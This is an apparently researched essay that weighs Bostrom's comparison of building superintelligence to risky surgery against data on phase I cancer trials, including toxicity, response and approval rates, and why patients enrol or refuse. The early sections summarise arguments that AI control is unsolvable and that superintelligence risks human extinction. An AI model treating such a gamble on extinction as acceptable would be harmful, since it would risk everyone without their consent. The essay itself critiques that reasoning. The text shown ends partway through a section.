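# Dying patients who accept high-risk experimental treatment, and what they show about gambling with human extinction

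## The comparison and the terms it uses

Some people with advanced cancer, once the standard treatments have stopped working, volunteer to take a drug whose safe dose nobody yet knows. The drug may give them more time, do nothing, or kill them sooner than the disease would have. A few writers on artificial intelligence, chiefly the philosopher Nick Bostrom, use a gravely ill patient's decision about a dangerous treatment as a model for deciding whether to build superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking, and building it might kill everyone. These writers argue that a gamble that would be foolish for a healthy person can be sensible for a dying one, and that everyone now alive is dying, though most are dying slowly.

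Part of that reasoning is about medicine and can be checked. Hospitals have run such trials for decades, and researchers have counted the deaths and asked patients why they joined.

### Russian roulette or surgery

Bostrom was responding to a different comparison, Russian roulette. In April 2024 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a press roundtable that private companies were playing Russian roulette with the whole human race for private gain, and that this was unacceptable. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, hosted the event and reported the remark in *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*. By February 2026 Russell was criticizing governments, and Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell called letting companies play the game with every human being "a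 total dereliction of duty". Russell believes that each chief executive would like to disarm but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the executive.

Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy went further in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). They wrote that even a safer kind of AI would amount to playing the game "with a live round in almost every chamber". They argued that to control a system, people must be able to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. In their view, nobody can explain the choices of today's systems, and nobody can predict how a mind much cleverer than their own will pursue its goals, even if they know the goals. They concluded that the control problem has no solution. In 2023 they asked for a pause.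 By September 2026 Yampolskiy was telling the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a pause was not enough and that the world needed a permanent ban.

If nobody can verify that a system is safe, then nobody knows the odds. That is bad enough, but it doesn't show that nearly every chamber is loaded. To support that conclusion, Hunt and Yampolskiy add the historical claim that stronger beings have generally crushed or subjugated weaker ones. Readers who find this persuasive will put the risk very high, while others will be left with a large unknown.

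The roulette image packs several complaints together. Hunt and Yampolskiy mostly mean that the odds are terrible. Russell mostly means that somebody else is holding the gun and will keep the winnings. And anyone who uses the image at all takes for granted that the player was in no danger before the game began, so that putting the gun down costs nothing. (Hunt and Yampolskiy more or less spell this out: there is no hurry, they write, to develop superintelligence.)

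Bostrom attacks that last assumption. He opens his working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by stating that developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. A superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing, so on that view a world without one is not safe either.

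Bostrom's patient has advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, during which the daily chance of a fatal heart attack is small but rises, and the cumulative risk grows. A bypass operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it works, the patient gets many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how much risk the patient will accept, how much the patient cares about years far in the future, how much better life would be after a cure, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available if the patient waits. Bostrom thinks that each of these factors has a clear counterpart in the decision about AI. The more skilful surgeon, for instance, corresponds to progress in making AI safe. He admits that superintelligence may not be "launched" at a single moment, but treats the launch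 as one event to keep the reasoning clear.

This is the surgery argument. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, points out in a commentary that Bostrom has not abandoned his earlier view that superintelligence built too soon could well cause human extinction. Bostrom still accepts a large risk but claims that the gains outweigh it. The argument is not new. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, already includes the point that people alive now are at risk of dying within the century, that advanced technology might save them, and that anyone who counts only their interests should therefore favour faster development.

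Whether a gamble is more like Russian roulette or heart surgery depends on the baseline as well as the odds. The baseline is the length and quality of life a person can expect if they refuse the gamble. Russian roulette with one round in six chambers kills about 17% of the time, and a heart patient could reasonably accept surgery with the same risk. A healthy player risks decades of life, while Bostrom's heart patient risks months. The average person alive has about 40 years left, by the rounded figure Bostrom uses in his models. The heart patient comparison therefore understates what most people would be risking, and for a person of average age the surgery argument has to rest mainly on the size of the prize.

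### AGI, superintelligence and extinction gambles

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the human-level stage that comes before superintelligence. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell described AGI as systems that are as intelligent as humans and almost certainly more capable in every relevant respect. He said such systems would be more powerful than people in a real sense, and people would then have to keep power over them forever. AGI as he describes it is close to superintelligence, and many writers use the two terms almost interchangeably.

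Hunt and Yampolskiy use "superintelligence" for something more extreme, a system that improves itself until it is a thousand times cleverer than people, then a million times. Bostrom chooses not to define either word precisely because, he says, his reasoning does not depend on where the line falls. That seems mostly right. His argument requires a system good enough at science to end most disease and ageing, and powerful enough that a failure could kill everyone. It also requires a gap between the day developers have such a system and the day they deploy it at full scale, because he proposes that they hurry to build it and then perhaps pause before full deployment.

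An extinction gamble is a choice that risks killing everyone for a chance at a very large benefit. The definition doesn't specify how likely the disaster is, so people who compare building superintelligence to roulette and people who compare it to surgery can agree that it is an extinction gamble and still disagree about whether to take it. The definition also excludes catastrophes that don't kill everyone, such as an AI killing a billion people or leaving everyone alive but powerless. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

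The surgery comparison tends to obscure an ambiguity in the phrase "everyone dies." As things stand, everyone now living will die over the next century or so, while others are born and carry on. In an extinction, everyone would die together and nobody would come after them. Bostrom can compare these outcomes only because he adopts the person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who exist now count. If people who might be born later also count, then old age kills each person but not humanity, and the operation risks killing a humanity that was not dying.

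Bostrom says openly that he counts only existing people. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that the world is a simulation, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and warns that other important factors would have to be considered before anyone could say which timeline is best. These are real qualifications, but the sentence about surgery that opens the abstract does not mention the restriction to existing people, and people are likely to repeat that sentence.

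### Drugs that nobody has finished testing

Bypass surgery is a generous comparison in one respect. Surgeons have done the operation for decades, so a cardiologist can tell a patient roughly how often it kills. Nobody has ever launched a superintelligence. A closer medical comparison is a patient who takes a new drug when it is first tested in people, because the doctors do not know the odds either.

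A phase I trial is the first stage of testing a drug in people, and its main purpose is to find a safe dose. Stony Brook Medicine's *The Four Phases of Clinical Trials*, the hospital's guide for cancer patients, describes the aim as finding the highest dose that patients can tolerate, the schedule for giving it, how the drug works and what harm it does. These trials usually enrol 15 to 30 people, according to *Clinical Trials Take Place in Phases*, an archived page of the US National Cancer Institute. In cancer trials, most participants have disease that has come back or has not responded to standard treatment, and one trial may include patients with quite different cancers. Doctors also watch for signs that tumours are shrinking, but that isn't the trial's main aim.

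A phase II trial tests whether the drug has any effect on the disease. It gives the dose chosen in phase I to a somewhat larger group, usually under 100 people, who all have the same kind of cancer. A phase III trial randomly assigns 100 to several thousand people to either the new drug or the standard treatment, and compares how long they live, how long before their disease gets worse and how well they feel. Phase III is the first stage at which researchers can tell with any confidence whether the drug is better than the standard treatment.

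MD Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Texas, explains in *Phases of Clinical Trials* that "Treatments move through the phases, but patients do not." A person who joins a phase I trial normally takes part only in that phase. If the drug turns out to be good, later patients will benefit most, because they will get it at the right dose and for the right cancer.

Two routes in the United States let patients receive an unapproved drug outside a trial. One is expanded access, sometimes called compassionate use, which is run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator. FDA's *Expanded Access* says it is for patients who have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease, have no satisfactory alternative and cannot enrol in a trial, where the possible benefit justifies the possible risk. Its aim is to treat the patient rather than to gather information about the drug,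 which is the purpose of a trial.

Right to Try is a 2018 federal law that lets some patients ask a manufacturer for an experimental drug, through a doctor, without FDA review. According to FDA's *Right to Try*, the patient must have a life-threatening condition, have used up the approved treatments, and be unable to join a trial of the drug. The drug must already have completed a phase I trial. Under either route the company may refuse, so patients can request a drug but have no right to receive it, according to NYU's *Working Group on Compassionate Use & Preapproval Access Frequently Asked Questions*.

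Because of the phase I condition, even the law that went furthest in letting dying people take their own risks does not let them be the first to take a drug. A small group must already have taken it under observation. So of all these patients, phase I volunteers come nearest to the position of people facing a technology that nobody has tried.

### What the comparison has to establish

The medical case can support an extinction gamble only if dying patients actually accept large risks. This assumption could be wrong in two ways. The trials might be less dangerous than their reputation suggests, in which case joining one is little evidence of a willingness to take large risks. Or most eligible patients might decline, which would make the volunteers an unusual group whose choices are weak evidence of what dying people in general think reasonable.

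The patients must also accept the risk for sound reasons. People may take a gamble because they understand it and judge it worth taking or because they misunderstand it, and the choice looks the same from outside. If a patient enrols in a phase I trial believing it is a treatment designed for his or her benefit, the decision to enrol is no evidence that the gamble was a good one. Some sound reasons would not support the argument about AI either. A patient might join partly to help people who later get the same cancer, which is an excellent reason, but human extinction would leave no future patients to help.

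The grounds must also carry over from one person's decision to a decision that affects everyone, and on their face the two cases differ. A patient stakes his or her own life, after talking with a doctor, and can decline the treatment. The developers of a superintelligence would stake the lives of eight billion people, many of them young and healthy, and almost none of whom were asked. Russell's complaint about who holds the gun concerns this difference, and Bostrom's point about the baseline does not answer it. A shorter life expectancy may make a patient's own gamble wiser, but it does not entitle a surgeon to operate on other patients without their consent.

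Bostrom compares expected years of life with and without superintelligence, and his calculation would come out the same even if every cancer patient refused experimental treatment. The surgery image adds a familiar case. Most people already think it reasonable for someone with a fatal illness to accept a serious risk of dying sooner, and the image encourages them to extend that judgement to AI. But they formed it about cases where the patient consents, only the patient is at risk, and someone other than the surgeon has usually looked at the evidence. Anyone using the comparison has to show how much of that judgement still holds without those conditions.

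## What a phase I cancer trial offers its patients

People who join the same phase I trial take different gambles, because the first patients get much less of the drug than the last. The lower dose reduces their risk of harm and probably their chance of benefit too.

### How the dose goes up

Doctors begin with a dose that animal studies suggest people will tolerate easily, and raise it in steps. The traditional method is the "3 + 3" design, as Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues explain in *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (2023). Three patients take the lowest dose, and doctors watch them for a fixed period, typically a few weeks, for dose-limiting toxicities. These are side effects defined before the trial as severe enough to argue against a higher dose. If none of the three patients has one, three new patients take the next dose up.

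Under the usual stopping rule, the dose goes up if none of the three patients has a dose-limiting toxicity. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the dose goes up only if none of them has such a toxicity. Escalation stops once two patients at the same dose have had a dose-limiting toxicity. The next lower dose becomes the maximum tolerated dose, and later trials normally use that dose or one close to it.

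Suppose a dose causes a serious toxicity in a fraction p of patients. The trial moves past that dose if none of the first three patients has the toxicity, which has probability (1 − p)³, or if exactly one does and none of the next three do, which has probability 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³. The total is about 91% when p is 10%, 49% when p is 30%, and 17% when p is 50%. So the trial will usually move past mild doses and stop at very harsh ones, but it has about an even chance of moving past a dose that seriously harms three patients in ten. Some of the last patients to join will get more than the dose doctors eventually settle on.

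The first patients may get too little of the drug to benefit. If the final dose turns out to be much higher than the starting dose, Heynemann and colleagues point out, this will be true of a large share of participants. *First-in-human phase I study to evaluate safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics, pharmacodynamics, immunogenicity* reports a trial of the drug PF-07209960 at six doses, from 1 to 30 mg. Of the 13 patients with assessable tumours who took 15 mg or less, none responded. Of the 16 who took 20 or 30 mg, two responded, one for nine and a half months and the other for three. These results fit the worry about under-dosing but don't prove it, because even if one patient in eight responded at every dose, there would be about a one-in-six chance of seeing no response among the 13.

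There is also some evidence that early patients do better than this suggests. *Dose-Levels and First Signs of Efficacy in Contemporary Oncology* covers 317 trials published between 1997 and 2009, which typically tested five dose levels. In the 170 trials that recorded the dose level at which signs of activity first appeared, the median was the lowest level. But a single patient's improvement counts as a first sign, and 64 of the 317 trials produced no sign at any dose.

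Trial designers have tried to give fewer patients weak doses. In model-based designs, investigators use a statistical model to estimate how toxicity rises with dose, and update it as results come in. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) describes these designs as recently popular. Many trials now also add an expansion cohort, a further group of patients who all take the chosen dose. These patients are formally still in a phase I trial, but by the time they join, doctors know a good deal about the drug.

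### How often the drug kills and how often tumours shrink

The most detailed count of deaths is in *Early drug development in solid tumours* (Chihara, Lin and colleagues, 2022). It uses the records of 13,847 patients with solid tumours in 465 phase I trials that the US National Cancer Institute sponsored between 2000 and 2019. The trials' investigators judged that treatment had possibly, probably or definitely caused the deaths of 93 patients, or 0.67%. The rate did not change significantly over the two decades.

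Many more people, 1,111 or 8.0%, died of any cause while on a trial. Most of these deaths came from the cancer, and the proportion that investigators attributed to its progression rose from 70% in the early 2000s to 91% in the period starting in 2013. The rate of treatment-related death was 1.7% among patients too unwell to work and 0.7% among fitter patients.

The 0.67% figure may understate the danger of the riskiest trials. Chihara and colleagues warn that their data under-represent first-in-human trials, and the worst unexpected reactions come when a drug is first given to people. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London took an antibody called TGN1412 and became critically ill within hours. Adashek, LoRusso and colleagues (2019), in *Phase I trials as valid therapeutic options for patients with cancer*, call such catastrophes uncommon and estimate that between 0.5% and 2% of phase I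 patients die from causes at least possibly related to the drug. Even 2% is much lower than most people would guess from the phrase "high-risk experimental treatment".

Serious harm short of death is much more common. In the NCI trials, 16.9% of patients had severe or life-threatening neutropenia (a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection), 6.5% had severe anaemia and 5.1% had severe fatigue. Some of these are laboratory findings that a patient may hardly notice, so adding these percentages together would exaggerate how much patients suffer. Earlier reviews of phase I trials reported rates of life-threatening toxicity of 10% to 19%.

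But among the 9,325 NCI patients whose tumours the investigators assessed, 12.2% had an objective response, and 2.7% had a complete response, meaning that their visible cancer disappeared. The overall response rate rose from 4.2% in the NCI's trials of the 1970s and early 1980s to 9.6% in 2000–05 and 18.0% in 2013–19.

An individual patient's chance of responding may be quite different from either 18% or 12%. A third of the patients were not assessed, and if none of them responded, the overall rate falls to about 8%. Among assessed patients, 30.5% of those with ovarian cancer responded, compared with 2.9% of those with pancreatic cancer. Trials of drug combinations had a response rate of 15.8%, compared with 3.5% for trials of a single drug. Many combinations include a drug that the FDA has already approved, so that drug may account for some of the responses.

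Tao, Kartika and colleagues (2020), in *Phase I trials and therapeutic intent in the age of precision oncology*, explain another way in which averages mislead. Most reviews pool the patients from every trial and calculate a single response rate, but investigators add large expansion cohorts to the trials that are already going well. For example, ten trials might each enroll 20 patients. In nine of them one patient responds, or 5%. In the tenth 40% respond, so the investigators add 200 more patients, who respond at the same rate. The pooled rate is now about 24%, though a patient choosing among the ten at the outset would most likely have joined a trial with a 5% rate.

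The gap is also large in real trials. Across 37 earlier analyses, the pooled response rate averaged 10.4%. Five of them, two of which covered only children, also gave the median trial's response rate or the data to calculate it, and those medians averaged 4.1%. Tao and colleagues add that only three of the 37 analyses included unpublished trials, which probably had worse results. Publication bias shouldn't much affect the NCI figures, which come from the sponsor's own records, and the NCI keeps its expansion cohorts small, so it is striking that the 3.5% rate in its single-drug trials is so close to the 4.1%.

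A few tumours shrink even on placebo. Adashek and colleagues cite a review of 47 randomized trials in which 2.7% of placebo patients had a response, but they believe from their own clinical experience that the true figure for advanced cancer is under 1%. If the review's figure is closer to the truth, much of the response rate for a typical untested single drug may not be due to the drug.

Patients who respond to a drug also don't necessarily live longer. The NCI database doesn't record how long responses lasted or how long patients lived. Adashek and colleagues, who are optimistic about phase I trials, concede that the wider evidence is mixed. One analysis found that large gains in response predicted longer survival, while others, in bowel, breast and lung cancer, found no correlation. They suspect that the link would be stronger for newer, more precisely targeted drugs.

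### How many patients get a drug that proves itself

Because tumour shrinkage is such a doubtful guide, Zhang, Fergusson and Kimmelman (2020), in *Proportion of Patients in Phase I Oncology Trials Receiving Treatments*, instead measured how often a phase I patient gets a drug that later turns out to be good. They counted a patient only if the FDA later approved the same drug, for that patient's kind of cancer, at the dose the patient had taken. Their sample of 1,000 trials that began between 2005 and 2010 included 32,582 patients, of whom 386 qualified. That is 1.2%, or about one in 83.

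That is lower than the approval rate for cancer drugs that enter human testing, which is roughly one in ten. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics Preceding Approval*, for example, found that 13 of 120 drugs (10.8%) won approval within eight years. The difference comes from the other two conditions. The drug may work in only one of the cancers included in the trial, and many patients take doses that doctors later discard as too low.

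In 2025 Ouimet, Fodor and colleagues applied the same test to phase 2 trials in *Proportion of patients in phase 2 oncology trials receiving treatments*. They randomly sampled 400 trials that began between late 2012 and late 2015, with 25,002 patients, and followed each treatment for seven and a half years. They found that 16.2% of patients (95% confidence interval 10.3% to 22.7%) got a treatment that the FDA later approved for their condition. The figure drops to 9.3% if one counts only approvals that a European scale rates as a substantial benefit.

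The two studies classify some trials differently than a hospital would. Ouimet and colleagues count phase I expansion cohorts as phase II, and they found no significant difference in approval odds between these cohorts and ordinary phase II trials. So a patient offered "a phase I trial" might face odds nearer to one in 83 if investigators are still searching for the dose, or nearer to one in six if they aren't.

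Counting the patients whose drug was eventually approved is an imperfect measure of how many benefited. It misses patients who responded well to a drug that never reached the market, perhaps because the company ran out of money. It also includes patients who got nothing from an approved drug, since even good cancer drugs do not work for many patients and some approved drugs do not lengthen life. The main advantage of the measure is that it relies on the results of later, larger trials.

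### A thousand volunteers

Putting these rates side by side for 1,000 people entering phase I trials gives the following.

| What happens | Out of 1,000 entrants | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment kills them | about 7 | Chihara and colleagues |
| They die of any cause during the trial | about 80 | Chihara and colleagues |
| They have a life-threatening side effect | 100 to 190 | earlier reviews cited by Ouimet and colleagues |
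| Their tumour shrinks past the set limit | about 122, or 82 if nobody without an assessment responded | Chihara and colleagues |
| The same, at the median trial's rate | about 41 | Tao and colleagues |
| They get a drug and dose later approved for their cancer | about 12 | Zhang and colleagues |

These rates come from different samples of trials. The NCI trials enrolled patients with solid tumours over two decades and often tested combinations, while the 1.2% comes from a separate set of trials that began within a few years of each other. The 12 are therefore not a subset of the 122, and subtracting one row from another would not give a meaningful figure.

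Ouimet and colleagues list some successful cancer drugs and the number of patients doctors must treat with each for one to have a good outcome, which ranges from about 2.6 to 9.7. If the 12 patients took drugs of that quality, between one and five of them would owe a good outcome to the trial, fewer than the seven whom the treatment killed. This estimate is very rough, and it leaves out anyone helped by a drug that the FDA never approved. Still, it suggests that the chance of a lasting benefit in a dose-finding trial may be no larger than the chance of death from the drug, which is a much worse prospect than the 122 responses alone would suggest.

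Trials also take up some of the little time patients have left. *Clinical outcome and prognostic factors for Asian patients* covers 414 people in 40 phase I studies. Their median survival was 10.1 months, and 17.4% died within 90 days. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell whether the trials lengthened or shortened anyone's life. Many patients also take the drug only briefly. *Contemporary Characteristics and Outcomes of Pediatric Oncology Patients* describes a set of early trials in which children spent a median of a month and a half on therapy. Still, 54% of the children with blood cancers responded in their first trial, compared with 19% of those with solid tumours outside the brain.

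Trials require extra blood tests, scans, biopsies and hospital visits, and researchers have begun to call the days lost to them "time toxicity". A patient with ten months to live who loses two months this way has lost a fifth of their remaining life. But Heynemann and colleagues note that some patients like the closer monitoring.

### Whether a phase I trial counts as treatment

Oncologists and ethicists have argued for years about how to describe phase I trials to patients. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), the main professional body for US cancer doctors, holds that investigators can and should present enrolment as offering the "prospect of a direct medical benefit". The NCI titled its account of the Chihara study *Phase 1 cancer clinical trials benefit participants*, but wrote only that such trials may help participants more than people used to think.

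Adashek and colleagues make the fullest case for this side. Most phase I patients have cancers that have already grown despite the standard drugs, so a modest chance compares well with their other options. The best modern trials also have response rates far above the average. Larotrectinib, a drug for tumours with a rare genetic fault called an NTRK fusion, produced responses in 75% of patients in the phase I part of its study. The FDA approved ceritinib, for a genetically defined lung cancer, based on a 58% response rate in a phase I trial. When investigators use a genetic marker to choose patients, response rates average about 42%.

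Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University and a co-author of both approval studies, is the best-known critic. He told Healio, in *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies* (2025), that the risk of a phase I trial is justified by its scientific value, not by the prospect of getting a drug that works. In his view, anyone who calls the trial "treatment" is claiming that its balance of risk and benefit is at least about as good as that of standard care, and a doctor's intention to help doesn't establish that. He argues that giving the drug is a research procedure, comparable to taking a biopsy for study.

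Part of Kimmelman's evidence is that some trials exclude patients whose tumours doctors cannot safely biopsy, and it would be unethical to refuse someone a real treatment on that ground. Adashek and colleagues answer that an unfair entry rule does not show whether the drug works. They are right, but Kimmelman's claim is largely about what the trial is for, which the rule does reveal.

They also answer the argument from low approval rates by noting that companies drop drugs for reasons other than failure, such as the cost of later trials, which can exceed $100 million. No doubt some good drugs are lost that way, but there is little sign that many are. Ouimet and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomized trials in solid tumours that found no survival advantage for experimental drugs in phase II and a modest one in phase III. The pooled hazard ratios, which compare death rates in the experimental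 and control groups, were 1.02 and 0.88, where 1 means no difference. If the drugs that survive phase I do not lengthen lives on average in phase II, the larger group entering phase I is unlikely to do so.

Much of the disagreement arises because each side tends to cite the trials that suit it. ASCO's description seems fair for a patient whose tumour carries the fault that a new drug attacks, or who joins an expansion cohort after earlier patients have responded. Kimmelman's seems fair for a patient in the first few cohorts of an untested single drug, and a doctor who offers that trial as a treatment is giving a false impression. Under Kimmelman's description, researchers also have greater obligations, because they must learn as much as they can from as few patients as possible and tell volunteers plainly that they are unlikely to benefit.

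The research does benefit other people. A patient's chance of getting a drug that will be approved rises from one in 83 in the dose-finding stage to one in six in the next stage. Much of that improvement comes from phase I trials weeding out bad drugs and bad doses.

### How far "high risk, small benefit" is accurate

"Small benefit" is a fair description of most dose-finding trials, but it understates the benefit of some modern, genetically targeted ones. "High risk" is misleading if it means that the drug is likely to kill. A treatment-related death rate of 0.67% is about one twenty-fifth of the risk in a round of Russian roulette, and 2%, the top of the published range, is about one eighth. Phase I volunteers mostly risk serious illness from the drug and losing some of the good weeks they have left.

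Phase I volunteers are a weaker precedent for an extinction gamble than their reputation suggests. Bostrom's heart patient takes a large risk for a large benefit, while a typical phase I volunteer accepts a small chance of death from the drug in return for a small chance of a modest benefit. The volunteer's doctor can also give rough odds based on decades of records, though many patients still believe the odds are much better than they are. Joining a trial shows that a dying person will tolerate considerable toxicity for a slim chance of benefit, but not that he or she would accept a one-in-six chance of immediate death.

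## Why patients enrol and why others decline

Most people who join phase I trials say they hope the drug will shrink their tumour, even though the trial's main purpose is to find a dose. Their reasons matter to the comparison with AI because some, such as having run out of other treatments, may not apply to a healthy person facing a gamble with human extinction.

### What volunteers give as their reasons

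The largest of these surveys, *A study of motivations and expectations of patients* (Dolly, Kalaitzaki and colleagues, 2016), covered 402 people on their first visit to the phase I clinic at the Royal Marsden, a London cancer hospital. Of these, 396 filled in the first questionnaire before they met the trial doctors. Patients scored five possible reasons separately, so they could give more than one the top mark. Of those who answered each question, 84% gave the top mark to tumour shrinkage, 56% to having no other treatment, 44% to their doctor's recommendation, 38% to helping others and 24% to their family's wishes.

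Nurgat, Craig and colleagues (2005) questioned a much smaller group, 38 patients who had already consented, in *Patient motivations surrounding participation in phase I and phase II clinical trials*. A possible health benefit was "very important" to 89% of them, trust in the doctor to 66%, and closer monitoring to 58%. Only 17% gave helping future patients as a reason. Seventy-one percent strongly agreed that living as long as possible mattered most to them, a preference many other dying people don't share.

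A questionnaire can only measure the reasons its designers thought of, so interviews are a useful check. *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials* (Escritt, Mann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 13 interview and focus-group studies with 328 participants. The main motive in every study was hope of benefit, which could mean a cure, more time, or better days with fewer symptoms. Many patients were willing to take risks because they saw the trial as their last chance of treatment. Others joined because they trusted their doctors. One reasoned that "The doctors would not advise this treatment if it were not effective". Parents of young children wanted more time with them. Some families urged a reluctant patient to enrol, particularly families who weren't ready for the patient to die.

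Patients also wanted to be doing something. Van Lent, van der Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Patient values in patient-provider communication*, analysed 32 recorded conversations between Dutch oncologists and patients considering an early trial. Among the values they identified were perseverance, which includes the wish to have tried everything, and autonomy, which includes the sense of control that some people get from taking part. When Daenen, van Driessche and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of palliative care into phase I oncology trials*, interviewed 16 trial patients in Belgium, many of them valued the hope and the regular follow-up that a trial gave them. "If you have nothing left, I think that's more difficult," one said. A patient with that motive gets something from the trial even if the drug fails, and the survival figures will not show it. (Whether hoping for a benefit means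 wrongly expecting one is a separate question, and a contested one.)

Altruism is a real but secondary motive. One participant in the Escritt review said, "If it doesn't help me, maybe it'll help the next". In other kinds of trial, altruism can come first. Jenkins and Fallowfield (2000), in *Reasons for accepting or declining to participate in randomized clinical trials*, surveyed 204 patients whose doctors had offered them randomized cancer trials, more than half of them women with breast cancer. The most common main reason for joining was benefit to others, at 23%, just ahead of trust in the doctor. Perhaps patients who can still fall back on a standard treatment are freer to think about other people.

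These volunteers ranked altruism low among their reasons for enrolling, which slightly strengthens the comparison with AI, since extinction would leave no later patients to help. Most of them would apparently have joined for their own sake, even without that motive.

### A one-in-ten chance of dying

In *Patients' Decision-Making Process Regarding Participation in Phase I Oncology Research* (2006), Agrawal, Grady and colleagues asked volunteers how much danger they would accept, which none of these surveys measured. Trained interviewers questioned 163 people who had consented to a phase I trial at one of five cancer centres. More than 90% said they would still take part if the drug had serious side effects, including a 10% chance of killing them.

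That is about 15 times the rate of treatment-related death in the National Cancer Institute's trials and five times the highest published estimate. It is not far below the one-in-six risk of Russian roulette. The real trials kill few people, but the volunteers seem to have been willing to accept far deadlier ones.

Agrawal and colleagues also found that 81% of the patients they interviewed had heard of hospice care, but only 6% had seriously considered it for themselves. For palliative care, which treats symptoms rather than the cancer, the figures were 84% and 10%. Far more patients named the drug's ability to kill cancer cells than its side effects as the information most important to their decision.

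The 10% risk was hypothetical, and people who have just made a hard decision have a motive to say that nothing would change their minds. A patient who could still withdraw might think again on reading "one in ten" on the consent form. In the Royal Marsden survey, 47% of patients expected their tumour to shrink even after talking to the trial team. A 10% risk of death is easier to accept for someone who expects a response than for someone who knows the chance is about one in eight, as it was for NCI patients. The question also stopped at 10%, so some patients may have been willing to accept a higher risk.

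Even so, more than nine in ten of the patients in the study by Agrawal and colleagues, who had run out of standard treatments, said they would accept a substantial risk of dying sooner for a chance of more life. Bravado would have to be very common among them to explain this result. It is the best direct evidence so far for the attitude that Bostrom attributes to his heart patient.

### Patients who say no

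The refusal rate depends heavily on which patients are counted. In *Barriers in phase I cancer clinical trials referrals and enrollment*, Ho, Pond and colleagues (2006) reviewed the records of all 667 new patients referred to the phase I clinic at Princess Margaret Hospital in Toronto between January 2000 and June 2005. Only 197 (30%) started a trial. Another 165 were ineligible at the first visit, most often because they were too unwell. For 84, the clinic recommended another treatment first, and for 56 there was no suitable trial or no free place. Another 26 deteriorated while waiting.

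Ninety-six patients refused. That is 14% of everyone referred, or 19% if we exclude those who were ineligible at the outset. But many of the others never had a real choice. Of the 293 patients who either enrolled or refused, 33% refused.

A later Dutch survey, *Decisional Conflict after Deciding on Potential Participation* (van Lent, de Jonge and colleagues, 2022), found almost the same proportion. It followed 116 patients at three hospitals who were eligible for an early trial. Three weeks after their first consultation, 39 (34%) had decided against taking part. The other 77 had decided to go on considering it, so the final number of refusals may have been higher. By contrast, only 1% of the Royal Marsden patients said no immediately after their consultation, while 84% said they were willing and 14% didn't know.

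Ho and colleagues took the reasons for refusal from doctors' notes. Patients could give more than one.

| Reason for refusing | Patients, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Wanted to pursue other treatment | 42 |
| Quality of life | 25 |
| Uncertain benefit | 21 |
| Burden of the trial | 16 |
| Did not want further treatment | 14 |
| Uncertain side effects | 11 |

Most of these people were not choosing palliative care. Of the 42 who wanted other treatment, 23 went on to conventional drugs, 12 to alternative remedies and 7 to a different trial. At most 39 of the 96 gave quality of life or a wish to stop treatment as a reason, about 8% of patients once those ineligible at the outset are excluded. The notes don't record how many of the 96 eventually entered palliative care, and van Lent and colleagues say patients who decline a trial usually move on to care aimed at symptoms.

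Fear of the drug was also the least common reason for declining. About twice as many patients doubted that it would help them. Refusal is therefore weaker evidence of risk aversion than one might expect. A person who turns down a phase I trial and takes an unproven herbal remedy instead is still gambling, though probably with less physical danger. Others wanted to spend the time on other things. The Dutch conversations included patients who had accepted that they were dying, and the researchers coded a value they called humanity, which covers not wanting to be a guinea pig.

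In the Dutch survey, patients who declined were less settled in their decision than those who went on considering a trial. They scored 34.6 on a 100-point scale of unresolved doubts and needs, against 27.7 for the others, and researchers treat anything above 25 as significant. An earlier American study reported nearly the same gap. This may mean that refusing is the harder choice, or that patients who refuse get less help. The difference faded once van Lent and colleagues accounted for patients' health, their satisfaction with the consultation and how quickly they had decided.

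### Who is missing from the surveys

Agrawal and colleagues report that more than 90% of patients would accept a 10% risk of death, but they asked only patients who had already agreed to join a trial. Those who had declined were the most likely to answer differently, and they were left out.

Patients are selected well before they see a consent form. *Perceptions and Referral Trends into Phase I Oncology Trials* covers 32 oncologists who refer patients to the Royal Marsden unit. They said that they usually raised the subject of a phase I trial themselves, and that patients did so less than 10% of the time. Nearly all considered how physically fit the patient was, and 59% considered whether the patient was likely to live more than three months. Patients who are very close to death, or who have told their oncologist that they want no more treatment, may never hear about a trial. Even the patients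 who declined in Toronto had been willing to attend a clinic devoted to phase I trials.

Some studies start counting even later. *Recruitment, outcomes, and toxicity trends in phase I oncology trials* (Menon, Davies and colleagues, 2021) covers 242 patients screened at a Melbourne hospital over six years, and defines a screening visit as one at which the patient signed the consent form. Its 18% "screen failure" rate includes people who turned out to be ineligible or changed their minds after signing, but not those who refused at the first conversation.

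Surveys also leave out some patients. The Dutch researchers approached 302 patients, of whom 193 gave written consent and only 116 ended up in the analysis, partly because some turned out to be ineligible for a trial. Of those who dropped out after consenting, 42% had little formal education, compared with 25% of those who remained.

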